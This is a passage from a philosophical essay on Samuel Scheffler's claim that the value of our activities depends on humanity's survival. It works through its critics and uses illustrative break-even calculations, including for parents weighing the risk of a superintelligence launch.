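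The justificatory dependency thesis is that we have good reason to care about things only if humanity will in fact continue. An engineer who has no idea that an extinction is coming still cares about her designs, but on this view she lacks the good reason she thinks she has. She may have weighed the evidence sensibly, so "justified" here can't simply mean being sensible about the evidence.

None of these claims can be true of everything. If nothing mattered without a human future, the loss of that future wouldn't matter either, and the people in the infertile world would have nothing to despair about. Scheffler accepts this and treats humanity's survival as an exception.

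### A drug for despair

Suppose that people in the infertile world have stopped seeing any value in what they do, and someone offers them a drug that would make them believe, falsely, that humanity will survive. If they took it, they would go cheerfully back to work. But Scheffler thinks that before taking the drug, they wouldn't expect it to make their work valuable again, only to make them think it was. This suggests that they accept the evaluative thesis.

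He then imagines an all-powerful being who offers them a choice between the drug and a real future for humanity, which they would be fully justified in believing in. Either offer would make their activities matter to them again, but he expects they wouldn't think the two equally good. If they took the drug, they would be mistaken to care about their activities as they did. Anyone who reacts this way accepts the justificatory thesis.

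The argument is meant to show that we hold these two views, not that they are true. Scheffler allows that people who lost confidence might be wrong, and that their activities might be as valuable as ever. He finds this hard to believe about cancer research, earthquake safety, or efforts to keep a particular community or tradition going. He is less sure about intellectual work. He imagines a historian who no longer sees the value of his planned research on Bulgarian military history, and a philosopher who feels the same about writing another article on John Rawls. We could say that they are mistaken, or that they have discovered that the value of such work depends more than we realised on its place in a continuing human history.

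The choice between the being's two offers is a weak test, because people have other reasons to prefer the real future. They may care about future people for their own sake, and most of us dislike being deceived. A violinist who was certain that playing quartets would be just as worthwhile in the last days of humanity would still choose the real future. A better test would be a drug that restored her interest in playing but left her aware that humanity was about to end. If she would take it as gladly as a patient takes an effective treatment for depression, she must think that her loss of interest was a symptom and that playing quartets was still worthwhile. Many violinists probably would take it. The engineer would have less reason to take the drug, because it would only make her enthusiastic about protecting cities that nobody was going to live in.

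Hedonism implies that the being's two offers are equally good for the person who accepts them if they make her equally happy for equally long. A hedonist can therefore agree that someone on the drug is badly mistaken about the value of her work but deny that the mistake makes her life worse.

### Alvy Singer's homework

Humanity will eventually die out, whatever anyone does. If early extinction would take the value out of our activities, it isn't obvious why late extinction wouldn't.

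Scheffler uses a scene from Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall* to illustrate the problem. Nine-year-old Alvy Singer has stopped doing his homework because he has read that the universe is expanding and will eventually break apart. A doctor assures him that this won't happen for billions of years. The scene is funny because the end is so far away, but Scheffler thinks Alvy might have a point if the universe were going to end soon after his natural lifespan.

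Scheffler isn't sure that we have any reason to treat the two cases differently. He suggests that we can't grasp ideas like "billions of years" because we judge what matters within a much smaller frame. This may explain why most of us stay calm, but it doesn't show that we are right to, and Alvy's reaction could be the reasonable one. In his replies to his critics, Scheffler admits that he has no solution.

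Susan Wolf draws the opposite conclusion from the same case. According to the Notre Dame review of *Death and the Afterlife*, she thinks Alvy should do his homework even if the end is coming in about eighty years, because he would still have plenty of time to do something useful with it. People who learned that humanity was about to end would be disoriented at first, but she sees no good reason why they shouldn't eventually "snap out of it".

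Wolf's reply works better for homework than for cancer research. A boy who learns to read at nine will use the skill for more than seventy years, so extinction in eighty years hardly affects him. But early extinction might come before a cure for cancer, whereas extinction in a billion years would leave time to help as many patients as any researcher could have hoped to help. Early extinction can therefore remove value from projects with a definite aim that late extinction would not.

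The puzzle remains for activities that have no deadline, like playing music or enjoying a meal. If a good meal is worth less without a human future, how long does that future have to be? It would be strange if a thousand years were enough and a hundred weren't. Unless someone can explain the difference, it seems more reasonable to agree with Wolf that such activities don't need a long future to be worthwhile.

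### If every life needs a later one

The philosopher Mark Johnston, who reviewed Scheffler's book for the Boston Review, thinks Alvy's problem can be turned into a refutation. He begins with what he calls Scheffler's weaker claim, that unless humanity has a future, the idea that things matter now is under threat.

Johnston points out that only some futures would help. He imagines Mafia-like families fighting each other across the galaxy, or people who do nothing except take part in reality shows. He would find a future without any worthwhile lives at least as demoralising as no future. If being demoralised is a good reason to think that people can live valuable lives only if others live after them, it seems an equally good reason to think that some of those later lives must be valuable too.

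The stronger claim leads to disaster. Number the generations from 1 to N, where N is the last.

- Nobody comes after generation N, so its lives have no value.
- Only generation N comes after generation N − 1, and the lives of generation N have no value, so those of generation N − 1 have none either.
- Only those two generations come after generation N − 2, so its lives have no value, and so on back to generation 1.

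Johnston compares this dependence on later generations to a Ponzi scheme, in which each investor's returns depend on the money of later investors. He also describes a mother at a dinner party who said that nobody can flourish without having children who flourish. The last people will have no children, so by her standard they will not flourish, and neither will their parents, nor any generation before them. Only an infinite series of generations could satisfy a condition like this. If the value of our projects depended on such a condition, Alvy would be right to give up his homework, because humanity will end.

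The regress refutes the stronger claim for anyone who thinks that at least one human life has been worthwhile. It doesn't refute the weaker claim, which requires only that there are people later. Generation N doesn't meet that requirement, but generation N − 1 does, because generation N will exist. The regress also doesn't refute the modest claim that a cancer cure needs future patients, or the attitudinal thesis, since people might lose confidence in their activities for bad reasons.

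But the weaker claim also has a strange consequence. Suppose a woman of the second-to-last generation has dinner with her daughter, who belongs to the last. They eat the same food and enjoy each other's company. If the value of these things depends on people existing later, the mother's evening is worthwhile because her daughter will outlive her, while the daughter's evening may be worth little or nothing. It is hard to believe that their evenings differ in this way.

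Johnston also rejects the weaker claim, but for a reason other than the regress. He thinks many goods are "self-standing", meaning that we can legitimately enjoy them even without a future. His examples include eating, conversation, lovemaking, music, games and stories. He adds the value of helping people in distress now, and of being thankful for what human beings have already had. Even the last people might feel this thankfulness, as some people do at the end of their own lives, though the approaching end would make it harder.

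A defender of the weaker claim could reply that we enjoy all these things in a world that still has a future, so our enjoyment doesn't prove that they would be worth as much without one. That is true, but the defender would still have to explain what is missing from the daughter's dinner. A better criticism is that some items on Johnston's list depend on the future more than others. He includes raising children, and most parents want their children to outlive them by many years, which the asteroid would prevent.

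Johnston accepts that many long-term plans and projects do presuppose a human future. The regress is no threat to this more moderate view, on which later generations supply only part of the value of earlier lives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each generation gets 8 units of value from goods that need no future, plus a fifth of whatever the next generation's lives are worth:

value of a generation's lives = 8 + 0.2 × value of the next generation's lives

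The last generation then gets 8, the one before it gets 9.6, the one before that gets 9.92, and earlier generations get still closer to 10. The last generation therefore loses a fifth of the value their lives would otherwise have had, the second to last loses 4%, and the third to last loses less than 1%. If the 8 were 0, every generation would get nothing, which is Johnston's regress.

A view of this kind also answers Alvy, because it implies that he loses something if humanity ends soon after he dies but practically nothing if it ends in billions of years. The formula shows that one can think an early end matters without having to worry about a late one, though it doesn't prove that value works this way.

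### Making up the loss

Even if humanity's end would make some of a person's projects pointless, she might find others just as good. Timmerman illustrates this with a family who spend years studying art to prepare for a trip to the Louvre, which burns down the night before their visit. They go cycling and visit Versailles instead, and have a better holiday than they would have had at the museum. They are right to be sorry about the Louvre, but the fire was good for them overall.

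Timmerman thinks the end of humanity could be like this for people who still had many years to live. They could find new work, for example as therapists or as advisers to people whose careers had lost their point. Nobody would need to save fuel or water for later generations, so people could live more comfortably. Above all, they would still have plenty of ways to help people already alive. If a cancer researcher left her job, an equally good scientist would probably replace her, so she makes less difference than she might think. Timmerman argues that she could be personally responsible for saving hundreds of lives by fighting global poverty instead.

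One might object that she could have done this anyway. Timmerman replies that the family could also have chosen the better holiday from the start, but wouldn't have without the fire. Suppose cancer research would have contributed 10 units to the researcher's well-being, and work against poverty would contribute 12. If only the news of humanity's end would make her switch, the news leaves her 2 units better off. If work against poverty would contribute only 7, she ends up 3 units worse off. Someone who had already chosen the best work for her has nothing better to find, unless the crisis creates it. Timmerman claims only that humanity's end *need not* make people worse off, and his argument shows this, but it is most reassuring for people who had chosen their projects badly.

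Doing good is also different from being well off. Saving hundreds of children is admirable, but it makes up for the researcher's own loss only if it improves her life. Timmerman cites evidence that charitable work makes people better off, but he takes no position on the more general principle that meaningful projects add to well-being.

For the woman of 40, time is the most important limit on taking up new projects. Timmerman notes that someone who learned of the extinction only just before dying couldn't take up new ones, and that nobody could pursue them for long if society collapsed. A person who dies in her sleep on the night of the extinction has no chance to switch, so if her work has lost its point, nothing makes up for that loss.

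### Lamenting the end

Timmerman argues that we could have good reason to lament humanity's end even if it left nobody worse off, so people's horror at the thought of it may not show that it would be bad for them. One reason to lament it is that the world would contain much less good than we had reasonably expected. He compares this to learning that a black hole will destroy a distant planet before intelligent beings can appear there and thrive for hundreds of millions of years. The news harms nobody on Earth, but it would be callous not to care.

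The other, more personal reason is that people in the infertile world may have made sacrifices for nothing, and may have to become quite different people to be happy again. A couple, for example, might have turned down jobs and chosen their home with future children in mind. Timmerman borrows a case from McMahan in which a 20-year-old can survive a fatal disease only by taking a treatment that erases her memories and changes her character. The treatment would give her sixty good years, but she could reasonably be sad about it even if taking it was in her interest.

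In *Time, Value, and Collective Immortality*, Cholbi (2015) also separates regret about extinction from personal loss. He draws on Galen Strawson's distinction between people who see their lives as continuing stories and "episodic" people, who have little sense that their present self existed in the distant past or will exist in the distant future. Cholbi thinks Scheffler's view suits people who want later generations to give their story a satisfying conclusion. An episodic person has no story to complete, but she can still hope that humanity survives, because a longer human history might contain more good. If this is right, an unfinished story is a loss only for people who think of their lives as stories. Cholbi knows of no systematic research into how common either outlook is.

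Some of the dismay may also be about *how* humanity ends. In *The Importance of a Good Ending*, Johansson (2015) questions whether the doomsday scenario shows that we care whether there are people long after our deaths, and suggests that Scheffler underestimated the importance of a good ending. An asteroid that kills everyone would be abrupt and violent. People might be much less dismayed if the last generation died peacefully in old age, after caring for each other well and finishing what they could. A good ending would still not help cancer research, but the last generation could work towards one, which Timmerman mentions as something they might sensibly do.

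### Who still loses, and how much?

These replies do not remove the loss for people whose work needs later generations. The size of that loss depends on how much of their lives they have put into the work and whether they have time to replace it with something else.

An engineer of 40 has spent 15 years designing a nuclear waste store that has to stay sealed for ten thousand years. Suppose, for illustration, that on the correct theory of well-being, a fifth of the value of each year of her life comes from protecting people in the distant future. If she learns now that humanity will end soon after her own death at 82, her past 15 years turn out to have been worth 3 years less than she thought. Her remaining 42 years would lose the equivalent of 8.4 years, or 4.2 if other work makes up half the loss. With that other work, she is worse off by the equivalent of 7.2 years in total.

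If she instead dies tonight along with everyone else, she loses her 42 remaining years and the value of her past work, which counts for another 3, making 45. If she dies alone tonight and her colleagues are certain to finish the store, she loses 42. The difference is 3 years because she loses her future years in both cases, and only the value of her past work depends on whether others survive. A hairdresser of the same age with no such project loses 42 years either way.

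Metz (2016), in *Reasons of Meaning to Abhor the End of the Human Race*, argues that we have reason to care so much about humanity's fate because we are attached to humanity, not because we contribute to it. On this view, the hairdresser could lose something too if she felt strongly enough about humanity. But if only desires about her own life count towards her well-being, as on Parfit's Success Theory, her attachment may give her a good reason to mourn humanity without making her own death any worse for her.

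## Is dismay at humanity's end self-regarding or altruistic?

If the hairdresser mourns humanity only for the sake of people who will never be born, her dismay is altruistic. She can set it aside when she asks what is best for herself, as she would her concern for strangers in a famine. But if she is dismayed partly because she would lose something from extinction, a selfish calculation that counts only her remaining years leaves out part of her loss.

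The distinction between self-regarding and altruistic dismay isn't perfectly sharp. Altruistic grief still makes the griever unhappy, and on the broadest desire theories she is worse off when even an altruistic wish fails. Most people's dismay is probably a mixture, so the useful question is how much of it counts toward self-interest.

### Calm about death, horrified by infertility

Scheffler thinks our dismay shows that we are less egoistic than we suppose. Everyone now alive will be dead in little more than a century, but nobody lists this among the world's major problems. Many people are terrified of dying, but few conclude that their work is pointless because everyone they know will die. The infertility scenario differs only in that no strangers are born to succeed us, yet Scheffler expects that people would despair. He infers that in some practical respects the existence of those strangers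 matters more to us than our own survival, or even that of the people we love.

Our inability to prevent death doesn't seem to explain why we stay calm about it, because the people in James's novel can't prevent the end of humanity either, and they are not calm. Another possible explanation is that infertility, unlike ordinary death, would destroy society. Scheffler replies that "the end of society" here just means that no new people arrive, so the objection only renames the same concern. This reply is a little hasty, because living people would also lose the company of children, and they could miss that for their own sakes.

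Disappointed expectations might also explain the difference, since we grow up knowing that we will die but expecting humanity to continue. Scheffler agrees that we would be badly shaken if we had believed ourselves immortal until middle age, but he still doubts that people who had always known they were the last generation would fare any better. Yet people build satisfying lives knowing that they will die, and he doesn't explain why a last generation couldn't do the same knowing that nobody would follow them.

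### Depending on people without caring about them

Even if Scheffler's prediction is right, it may not show that people are unselfish. A shopkeeper who depends on her customers would despair if they all moved away, whether or not she cared about them for their own sakes.

Scheffler mostly accepts this. He says his argument supports the claim that our peace of mind *depends* more on humanity's survival than on our own, which he distinguishes from the claim that we are more *motivated* to ensure humanity's survival than our own. He thinks that if the conclusion surprises us, it is mainly because we have overestimated how self-sufficient we are.

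According to Mark Johnston's Boston Review article, Susan Wolf and Harry Frankfurt objected to Samuel Scheffler's talk of the limits of egoism, arguing that his scenarios give us self-regarding reasons to want humanity to survive. If the prospect of extinction would destroy a person's confidence in what she values, it would also take away her motivation to live the kind of life she wants. She has a selfish reason to hope she never loses that motivation, just as she has a selfish reason to hope she never becomes severely depressed.

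Scheffler answered that it matters little whether we call this dismay "egoism". He thought it remarkable that we are so vulnerable to the fate of our species, even apart from our attachments to particular people.

That answer may be good enough for Scheffler, but someone considering an extinction gamble needs to know whether the reason is self-regarding. If Wolf and Frankfurt are right, she can't dismiss it as altruism. But their reason applies only to people who expect the end. If an astronomer discovered the asteroid decades in advance and told nobody, a person who cared only about keeping her confidence would have no complaint, and might even be grateful.

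### Would you die sooner to save humanity?

Scheffler thinks that we would sometimes be more motivated to save humanity than ourselves. He imagines choosing between dying sooner, with humanity surviving long afterwards, and living longer but alone on Earth after everyone else dies at once. He would choose the earlier death without hesitation.

He warns against reading this as altruism, despite the resemblance. He thinks almost nothing would matter to him in a world without other people. He would rather die with everyone else than live on alone, even though his death would save nobody. A completely selfish person could make the same choice if she expected her solitary years to be worse than nothing.

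Niko Kolodny, who edited Scheffler's book, suggested a variant that removes the loneliness. Suppose the woman of 40 can either die at 70, with humanity continuing, or live among other people until 82, when everyone dies with her. If she chooses to die at 70, she can't be doing it to avoid being alone.

She might still be choosing for other people's sake, for her own, or for both. Like the years the researcher would give up to guarantee the cure, her 12 years measure both kinds of concern together. We could try to separate them by asking how many years she would give up to save an equally large population on a distant planet that will never have contact with ours. If she would give up 10 years for them and 12 for humanity, at most 2 of the 12 reflect her own stake in humanity's future. Even those 2 might reflect loyalty to her species, which isn't selfish either. If she would give up nothing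 for the distant planet, her own stake could account for all 12.

### Johnston's demand for a fair test

Johnston has two main objections to the claim that humanity's survival matters more to us than our own or that of people we love. One is that the claim doesn't follow merely from our needing humanity to survive in order to value other things. Without the Big Bang we couldn't value anything, but it would be absurd to say that the Big Bang matters more to us than our children. A background condition like this is important only because of the things it makes possible.

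Scheffler had already answered a similar point about oxygen by saying that humanity's survival also matters to us for its own sake. But to make the comparison, we would still need to know whether humanity's survival matters more or less for its own sake than our friends and families do for theirs. We can't learn this from the number of activities that depend on humanity's survival.

Johnston also objects that Scheffler's test is unfair. Scheffler describes the infertile world in vivid detail, but he only implies the deaths of everyone we love, by noting that all living people will die. Johnston tries to construct a fairer pair of options.

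He first imagines that everyone you care about is in a prison that a bomb will destroy in sixty minutes. If you free them, they will live out their normal lives, but a doomsday device will wipe out humanity after the last of them has died. Humanity will survive only if you let them die now. Many people would probably open the prison, and if so, it is hard to maintain that strangers matter more to them than the people they care about.

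Yet this test is biased too. Future people vastly outnumber anyone's friends and relatives, so someone who cared only slightly about each future person might still let the prisoners die. Johnston therefore imagines that you are deeply attached to a tribe that includes half of humanity and has become infertile. If the tribe dies now, the other half will restore the world's population in about four generations, and humanity will then last for about three more generations. If you save the tribe, its members will live out their lives, but humanity will end sooner.

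Johnston admits he doesn't know what he would choose. He also expects people's predictions about themselves to be unreliable, partly because they would want to look good. Some people would certainly find the destruction of their tribe more demoralising than the later end of humanity. He concludes that imaginary cases stop giving clear answers at about the point where they become fair tests.

His cases compare humanity with people we love, and saving people we love is not exactly selfish. To test for selfishness, we could put only the chooser in the prison. She can die in an hour and humanity will survive, or she can go free and live out her life, after which humanity ends. This is close to Kolodny's choice. Someone who chose to go free would be treating her own remaining years as more important than everything that would have come after them.

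### Projects made for mortals

Johnston suggests another explanation for why we are calmer about death. We love people as mortals, knowing roughly how long they will live, so we have already partly come to terms with their deaths in old age. We don't think of the human species as having a familiar lifespan. Its approaching end would therefore shock us in a way that a grandmother's death at 90 does not, but this doesn't mean we care about it more.

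Altshuler uses a similar idea to reply directly to Scheffler. He points out that Scheffler compares our *eventual* deaths with humanity's *imminent* end. People who learn that they have only a month to live often abandon their projects. A better comparison would involve immortals who suddenly become mortal. They might have planned to record the death of every star, or to sail around the universe to find out whether it is infinite. Learning that they were mortal would ruin these projects, just as infertility would ruin ours.

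The thought of our own death doesn't make our projects seem pointless, because we chose them knowing we would die. Our sense of how much time we have affects everything from our careers to how long we spend over a meal. Since nobody can finish very much in one lifetime, it also makes sense to join in work that others will continue. On this account, humanity's survival matters so much to us *because* we have given up on our own, so we can't conclude that it matters more to us than our own survival.

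Altshuler then makes the stronger claim that concern for humanity's future is itself a concern for personal survival. We want to leave traces of ourselves, such as tombstones, children or works of art. These traces have to express something about who we were, which hair and nail clippings don't. Someone also has to recognise them, so nothing of us can continue without later generations. Altshuler thinks there may be a literal sense in which we survive this way. If there isn't, he says, our attitude may be irrational and still be a concern for our own survival.

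Altshuler discusses a 1961 editorial about nuclear war in which the political thinker Hans Morgenthau gave a similar explanation. Morgenthau thought that as religious belief declined, people replaced the hope of living forever with the hope that the world they left behind would last. A nuclear war that destroyed civilisation would take away this hope as well as their lives.

The idea that our projects are adaptations to mortality is convincing, but it doesn't establish the stronger claim that we pursue them to leave a trace. A researcher may join a fifty-year project because she can't finish it alone, yet do it entirely for the patients. We could ask whether she would be satisfied if another laboratory discovered the cure and everyone forgot her work. If she would, leaving a trace wasn't her main concern. Altshuler doesn't claim that it is everyone's only concern, and he accepts that people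 may have other reasons to value humanity's future.

Simone de Beauvoir agreed that our projects need other people to take them up, but as Altshuler explains, she denied that this need is egoistic. In her view, a person's projects determine what is in that person's interest. An engineer who builds a bridge wants people to cross it because that is part of what building a bridge is, not because their crossing benefits her further.

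This suggests that altruistic dismay and personal loss can go together. The engineer may build the bridge purely for other people's benefit and be dismayed for their sake if nobody is left to use it. But her work has also failed, and on a view like Parfit's Success Theory that failure makes her own life go worse. Her altruistic motives are no reason to leave that loss out of a calculation of her self-interest.

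### Apples and oranges

Hiller finds a simpler mistake in Scheffler's comparison. In the infertile world, everyone now alive will die and nobody will follow them, so we can't tell from our horror at that world which of the two we mind more.

His analogy is a traveller who crosses a desert with a dozen apples, a dozen oranges and no water. Losing the apples would be a nuisance, but if she had already lost them, losing the oranges would kill her. This doesn't make oranges more valuable than apples, because we could tell the same story with the fruit reversed. We are like the traveller after she has lost her apples, because nobody now alive can expect to live indefinitely and the continuation of humanity is all we have left.

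The table applies Hiller's invented numbers for the fruit to people, treating them as the value of each outcome to one self-interested person.

| | She and everyone now alive live indefinitely | They die at the usual ages |
|---|---|---|
| New generations follow | 110 | 100 |
| No new generations follow | 100 | 0 |

Losing all future generations might be 100 units bad for a person if people die at the usual ages, but only 10 units bad if they live indefinitely. People in Scheffler's scenarios die at the usual ages, so we can learn only the larger figure from them, not how much she would care about future generations if her own life had no fixed limit.

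One might object that fruit is only a means to staying alive, whereas people matter in themselves. Hiller replies that future people are in one way more replaceable than present ones. If our decisions mean that different but equally happy people will exist in 2200, we don't regard that as a tragedy, though we would feel very differently about replacing our friends.

He suggests asking people whether they would trade the present arrangement for one where everyone now alive lives indefinitely but no one else is ever born. He suspects that many, perhaps most, would accept. This is another armchair guess, and some people would refuse because they think endless life would be tedious.

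Even if he is right, the guess doesn't straightforwardly support an extinction gamble, because a gambler who loses ends up with neither her own life nor humanity's future. In the table, refusing is worth 100, success 110 and failure 0, so her break-even risk is only about 9%. The risk is this low because, with these values, humanity's survival is an almost perfect substitute for her own. If it were a poor substitute, refusing would be worth much less to her, and she could rationally accept a much higher risk.

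### Do we act as if we care?

Our behaviour might be better evidence than our reactions to stories. Hiller asks whether we would be as reckless about climate change if we expected to be its main victims. He reports that economists and psychologists generally find that people value benefits to future generations much less than benefits to themselves.

These findings fit the view that our dismay is mostly self-regarding, but they are weak evidence about extinction. One family's decision not to fly makes almost no difference to whether humanity survives, so a person might take the flight and still be willing to give up years of her life to prevent extinction. Hiller also mentions the criticism that economists study people's surface choices, while Scheffler looks for values people may not know they have.

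Other research supports the opposite view. The psychologist Erik Erikson argued that people, especially in later life, tend to become concerned about the generations after them, which he called generativity. This concern comes partly from wanting to leave a legacy. Altshuler would presumably treat that as a wish to survive, but Hiller says it isn't egoistic, since a person who wants a legacy must to some extent value the people who will preserve it. The same person could both wish to survive through a legacy and value the people who preserve it.

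Hiller discusses an old story about Abraham Lincoln that shows how hard motives are to identify. Lincoln stopped his coach to rescue some struggling pigs, then said he had acted selfishly, because leaving them would have bothered him all day. The philosopher Joel Feinberg replied that it would have bothered him only because he already cared about the pigs. Hiller thinks this doesn't settle the matter, because if Lincoln would happily have taken a pill to stop caring about pigs, perhaps he didn't value them at a deeper level.

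We could offer someone who is dismayed at humanity's end a similar pill, which would remove her concern about the future without changing her beliefs about it. If she would gladly take it, she mainly wants relief from her own distress. If she would refuse because she thinks the loss of humanity *ought* to matter to her, she is concerned about more than her peace of mind. Her refusal still wouldn't prove that her concern was altruistic, since an ambitious novelist might refuse the pill because she wanted to go on caring about her future readers.

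### How many generations does a selfish person need?

Even if much of the dismay is self-regarding, a self-regarding reason may require humanity to last for only a few generations after one's death, as Johnston points out. If only an imminent end would undermine our confidence, even horrible global warming might be acceptable from a purely selfish point of view, provided it came late enough. We would have to rely on benevolence to protect people beyond that point.

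Most of the other selfish reasons also have short horizons. The medical researcher needs 20 years for someone to finish her cure, and perhaps another century for it to help many patients. Someone who wants her descendants to remember her can hope for two or three generations, since few people know much about their great-great-grandparents. The engineer whose nuclear waste store must stay sealed for ten thousand years is an unusual exception.

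For most people, then, extinction in 300 years would cause almost no personal loss, although it would prevent as many future lives as extinction in 301 years. This limit doesn't help defend a gamble that could kill everyone tonight, because that would also remove the few generations a selfish person needs. It matters more for dangers that build up slowly. A self-interested woman who expects to die at 82 has little reason to pay for protection against a catastrophe three centuries away, but if she hopes to live another 1,400 years, she must expect to be alive when it happens.

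## Do one's children count in a self-interested reckoning?

Parents who dread extinction are usually thinking about their own children, not about people three centuries from now. Suppose a father of 52 and his daughter of 12 would each otherwise live to 82. If he alone dies tonight, in his sleep, he loses 30 years of life and she grows up without him. If everyone dies tonight, he loses the same 30 years, but she loses 70. He would think the second outcome far worse, but it may not be worse *for him*.

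In *Self and others*, Broad (1971) described common-sense morality as a form of self-referential altruism, on which we have special obligations to people connected with us, such as our family or country. He contrasted it with Neutralism, the view that nobody's good matters more than anyone else's and that our duty is to aim at the greatest total good. The father's concern is self-referential because he cares about this girl as *his* daughter, but it is still altruistic because he wants her good. It would be self-interested only if her good affected his own.

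### Her good is not his

The simplest answer is that a child's good is not part of the parent's own good. Darwall (2002), in *Welfare and Rational Care*, distinguishes what benefits a person from what she values, even when she values it rationally. He accepts that helping someone realise her values is nearly always a large part of helping her. But a father can value his daughter's life above his own without her life being part of his welfare.

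On this view, the father loses 30 years whether he dies alone or with everyone else. If everyone dies, his daughter loses 70 years, which is a terrible loss for her but does not add to his.

This answer makes sense of sacrifice. Suppose the father could save his daughter by giving up ten years of his life. If her 70 years counted fully as his gain, he would gain 60 years overall and would have sacrificed nothing. Mark Overvold raised this kind of problem for desire theories of well-being (Barrett 2025, *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*). The simplest desire theory implies that if someone badly injures himself for another person's benefit because, on balance, he wants to, he is better off for it.

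### Feelings and aims

A child's welfare can also affect a parent's indirectly. If a daughter died before her father, grief might ruin the rest of his life, but if they died at the same instant, he would never grieve. On a hedonist view, a catastrophe that killed her and spared him could easily be worse for him than one that killed them both.

His aims are different, because they can fail without his knowing. He has spent 12 years bringing up a child and wants to have raised a happy adult. If only he dies, her mother can finish raising her, but if everyone dies, nobody can. Even so, the asteroid is more like the avalanche in Parfit's example than like a father's own mistakes, so on the Success Theory her death alone does not make his life go worse. His life might go worse because his years of work as a parent came to nothing, but that is a smaller loss than his daughter's life.

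Barrett instead distinguishes desires by their target, the person for whose sake one has them. A father may want his daughter to win a prize for her sake or for his own, and the two desires can be equally strong and have the same object. Barrett proposes that only what we want for our own sake contributes to our welfare. He argues that the distinction applies even to desires that aren't a means to anything, so it isn't just the difference between wanting the prize for itself and wanting it for the warm glow it brings. For example, you can want a friend's child to survive an illness for the child's sake or for your friend's.

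This has the odd-looking consequence that the more purely the father loves his daughter for her own sake, the less he himself loses when she dies with him. If he also wants her to carry on the family business, partly for himself, that part of his desire may count toward his self-interest. But a proposal about which desires matter doesn't settle whether they still matter after the person who had them dies, and Barrett stays neutral on such further conditions.

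### A good they share

Close relationships may also be part of a good life in themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Relationship Goods* gives companionship, affection and intimacy as examples of goods that people can't enjoy outside relationships, and whose value is constitutive as well as instrumental. Hooker, in *Does Having Deep Personal Relationships Constitute an Element of Well-Being?*, argues that they are an element of well-being if, but only if, the other people have qualities that merit affection. If Hooker is right, the father's closeness to his daughter is good for him in itself, not merely because it makes him happy.

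However, this doesn't make extinction worse for him than if only he died. Either death ends the relationship tonight and deprives him of the same 30 years of her company, which the value of his remaining life already includes. To find an extra loss, we need the stronger claim that his daughter's *good*, and not just his relationship with her, is part of his own good.

According to a review of *First, Second, and Other Selves* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the philosopher Jennifer Whiting explains our concern for ourselves by starting from our concern for others. On her approach, loving a friend need not be an extended way of loving oneself, even if a friend is "another self," as Aristotle wrote.

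Suppose we accept the stronger claim anyway, and count each year of the daughter's life as a tenth of a year to her father. He then loses 30 years by dying alone and 37 by dying with her. Her grief at losing him would count against the ordinary death, so the true gap would be a little smaller. If her years counted fully, he would lose 100 by dying with her. That is hard to believe about his own interests, since it leaves no room for him to sacrifice them for hers and has him benefiting from her life for 40 years after he would have died anyway. A tenth is easier to accept, but it is hard to say why that is the right fraction.

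### Wanting them to outlive us

Few people hope to outlive everyone they love, and Scheffler asks why. One reason is that we don't want them to die young, whether or not we are there to see it. But he also finds less noble reasons. If we die first, they bear the grief and loneliness instead of us. We also avoid a series of separate losses, because losing each of them is "folded into" the one loss we can't avoid.

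Sudden extinction satisfies both of these selfish wishes. The father doesn't grieve, and he and his daughter die at the same moment.

Scheffler's remaining reason is the personal connection with the future that survivors give us, especially if they will remember us. Many people seem to feel that being "gone" really means being forgotten. Scheffler doesn't think this is irrational, since it need not involve any false belief about surviving death. But the connection comforts the living, and the father has it until he dies, provided he doesn't know what is coming. So in a sudden extinction, the only one of these reasons that clearly still applies is that his daughter dies at 12, which is a reason about her rather than him.

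Scheffler avoids making children central to his argument. They have a special role for their parents, but friends and other loved ones can also give a person a place in the future, and childless people want such a place too. He also sets aside evolutionary explanations of why we want descendants, because the relationships he has in mind aren't only biological and because explaining where a desire came from doesn't show that it isn't real.

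### What changes when a parent counts the child

A parent deciding about an extinction gamble may not care whether philosophers would call his concern for his daughter self-interested. He may just want to know whether including her changes the answer. Using the same break-even formula as before, we can add her years to his:

break-even risk = 1 − (his years + w × her years if they refuse) / (his years + w × her years if it succeeds)

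Here w is how much a year of her life counts compared with a year of his. If w is 1 and success adds 20 years to each life, they have 100 years in total if they refuse and 140 if the gamble succeeds. The break-even risk is then 1 − 100/140, or about 29%.

| Whose years count | Success adds 20 years to each life | Success brings each of them 1,400 years |
|---|---|---|
| Only the father's | 40% | 98% |
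| The father's, plus a tenth of the daughter's | 37% | 98% |
| Both equally | 29% | 96% |
| Only the daughter's | 22% | 95% |

The combined figure always lies between the father's own break-even risk and his daughter's. Counting her years can't bring it below 22%, however much he loves her, because below that risk the gamble is good for her too. Children therefore affect the result when the prize is modest, but when it is 1,400 years, parent and child want nearly the same thing and the father's love makes almost no difference. Appealing to people's children is thus a weak reply to someone who expects to live for centuries, unless it is used to argue for waiting.

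Counting a child can also make a parent more willing to gamble. If the daughter had an illness that would kill her in two years, and success would still give them 20 extra years each, the joint break-even risk would rise to 56%. A healthy father who expected the new treatments to come too late for him would have no reason to accept any risk for his own sake, but he might accept considerable risk for hers.

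### Do children and parents cancel out?

Bostrom suggests that concern for grandchildren favours a later launch of superintelligence, while concern for ageing parents favours an earlier one, and that the two may come to "roughly a wash". He finds it unclear whether concern for friends favours an earlier or later launch, since the very old have lost many of their friends and the very young haven't made many yet.

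The claim about kin makes some sense for the population as a whole. If a parent and child care equally about each other, their concern adds as much weight to the parent's interests as to the child's. The weights are unequal if parents care more about their children than their children care about them, which seems fairly likely when the children are small. Bostrom offers no data on this. It also matters who is deciding, because a 12-year-old girl may love her father but has no say in when anyone launches an AI.

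For one person, there is no reason to expect the effects of counting parents and children to balance. Suppose the father's mother is 80, with eight years left, and he counts himself, his mother and his child equally. If each would gain 20 extra years, the family's break-even risk is 36%, not far below the 40% he would accept for himself alone. Once his mother dies, it falls to 29%.

The imbalance is greatest for old people, whose parents are dead, and it affects timing even when the potential gain is enormous. The man of 80 wants a launch today although the risk is 50% and falling by a tenth each year. Suppose he has a granddaughter of 12, with the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. A launch today offers each of them 700 expected years. If they wait five years, the risk falls to about 30%. His expected years drop to about 530, because he may well die first, but hers rise to nearly 990.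 Together they gain about 120 years, so if he cares about her as much as himself, he should wait. Across a whole society, someone else's concern for a grandfather might offset his reasons for waiting, but that doesn't help him decide what he wants.

### Having children as insurance

In an economic model where people may die before they can enjoy their savings, the risk of death gives them a reason to enjoy things sooner. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) compares how an individual's mortality and the risk of human extinction affect this impatience.

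They assume that everyone faces the same chance m of dying in each period, whatever their age, and that humanity faces a constant chance M of extinction. People have no other reason to discount the future. A selfish individual then multiplies the value of each successive period by

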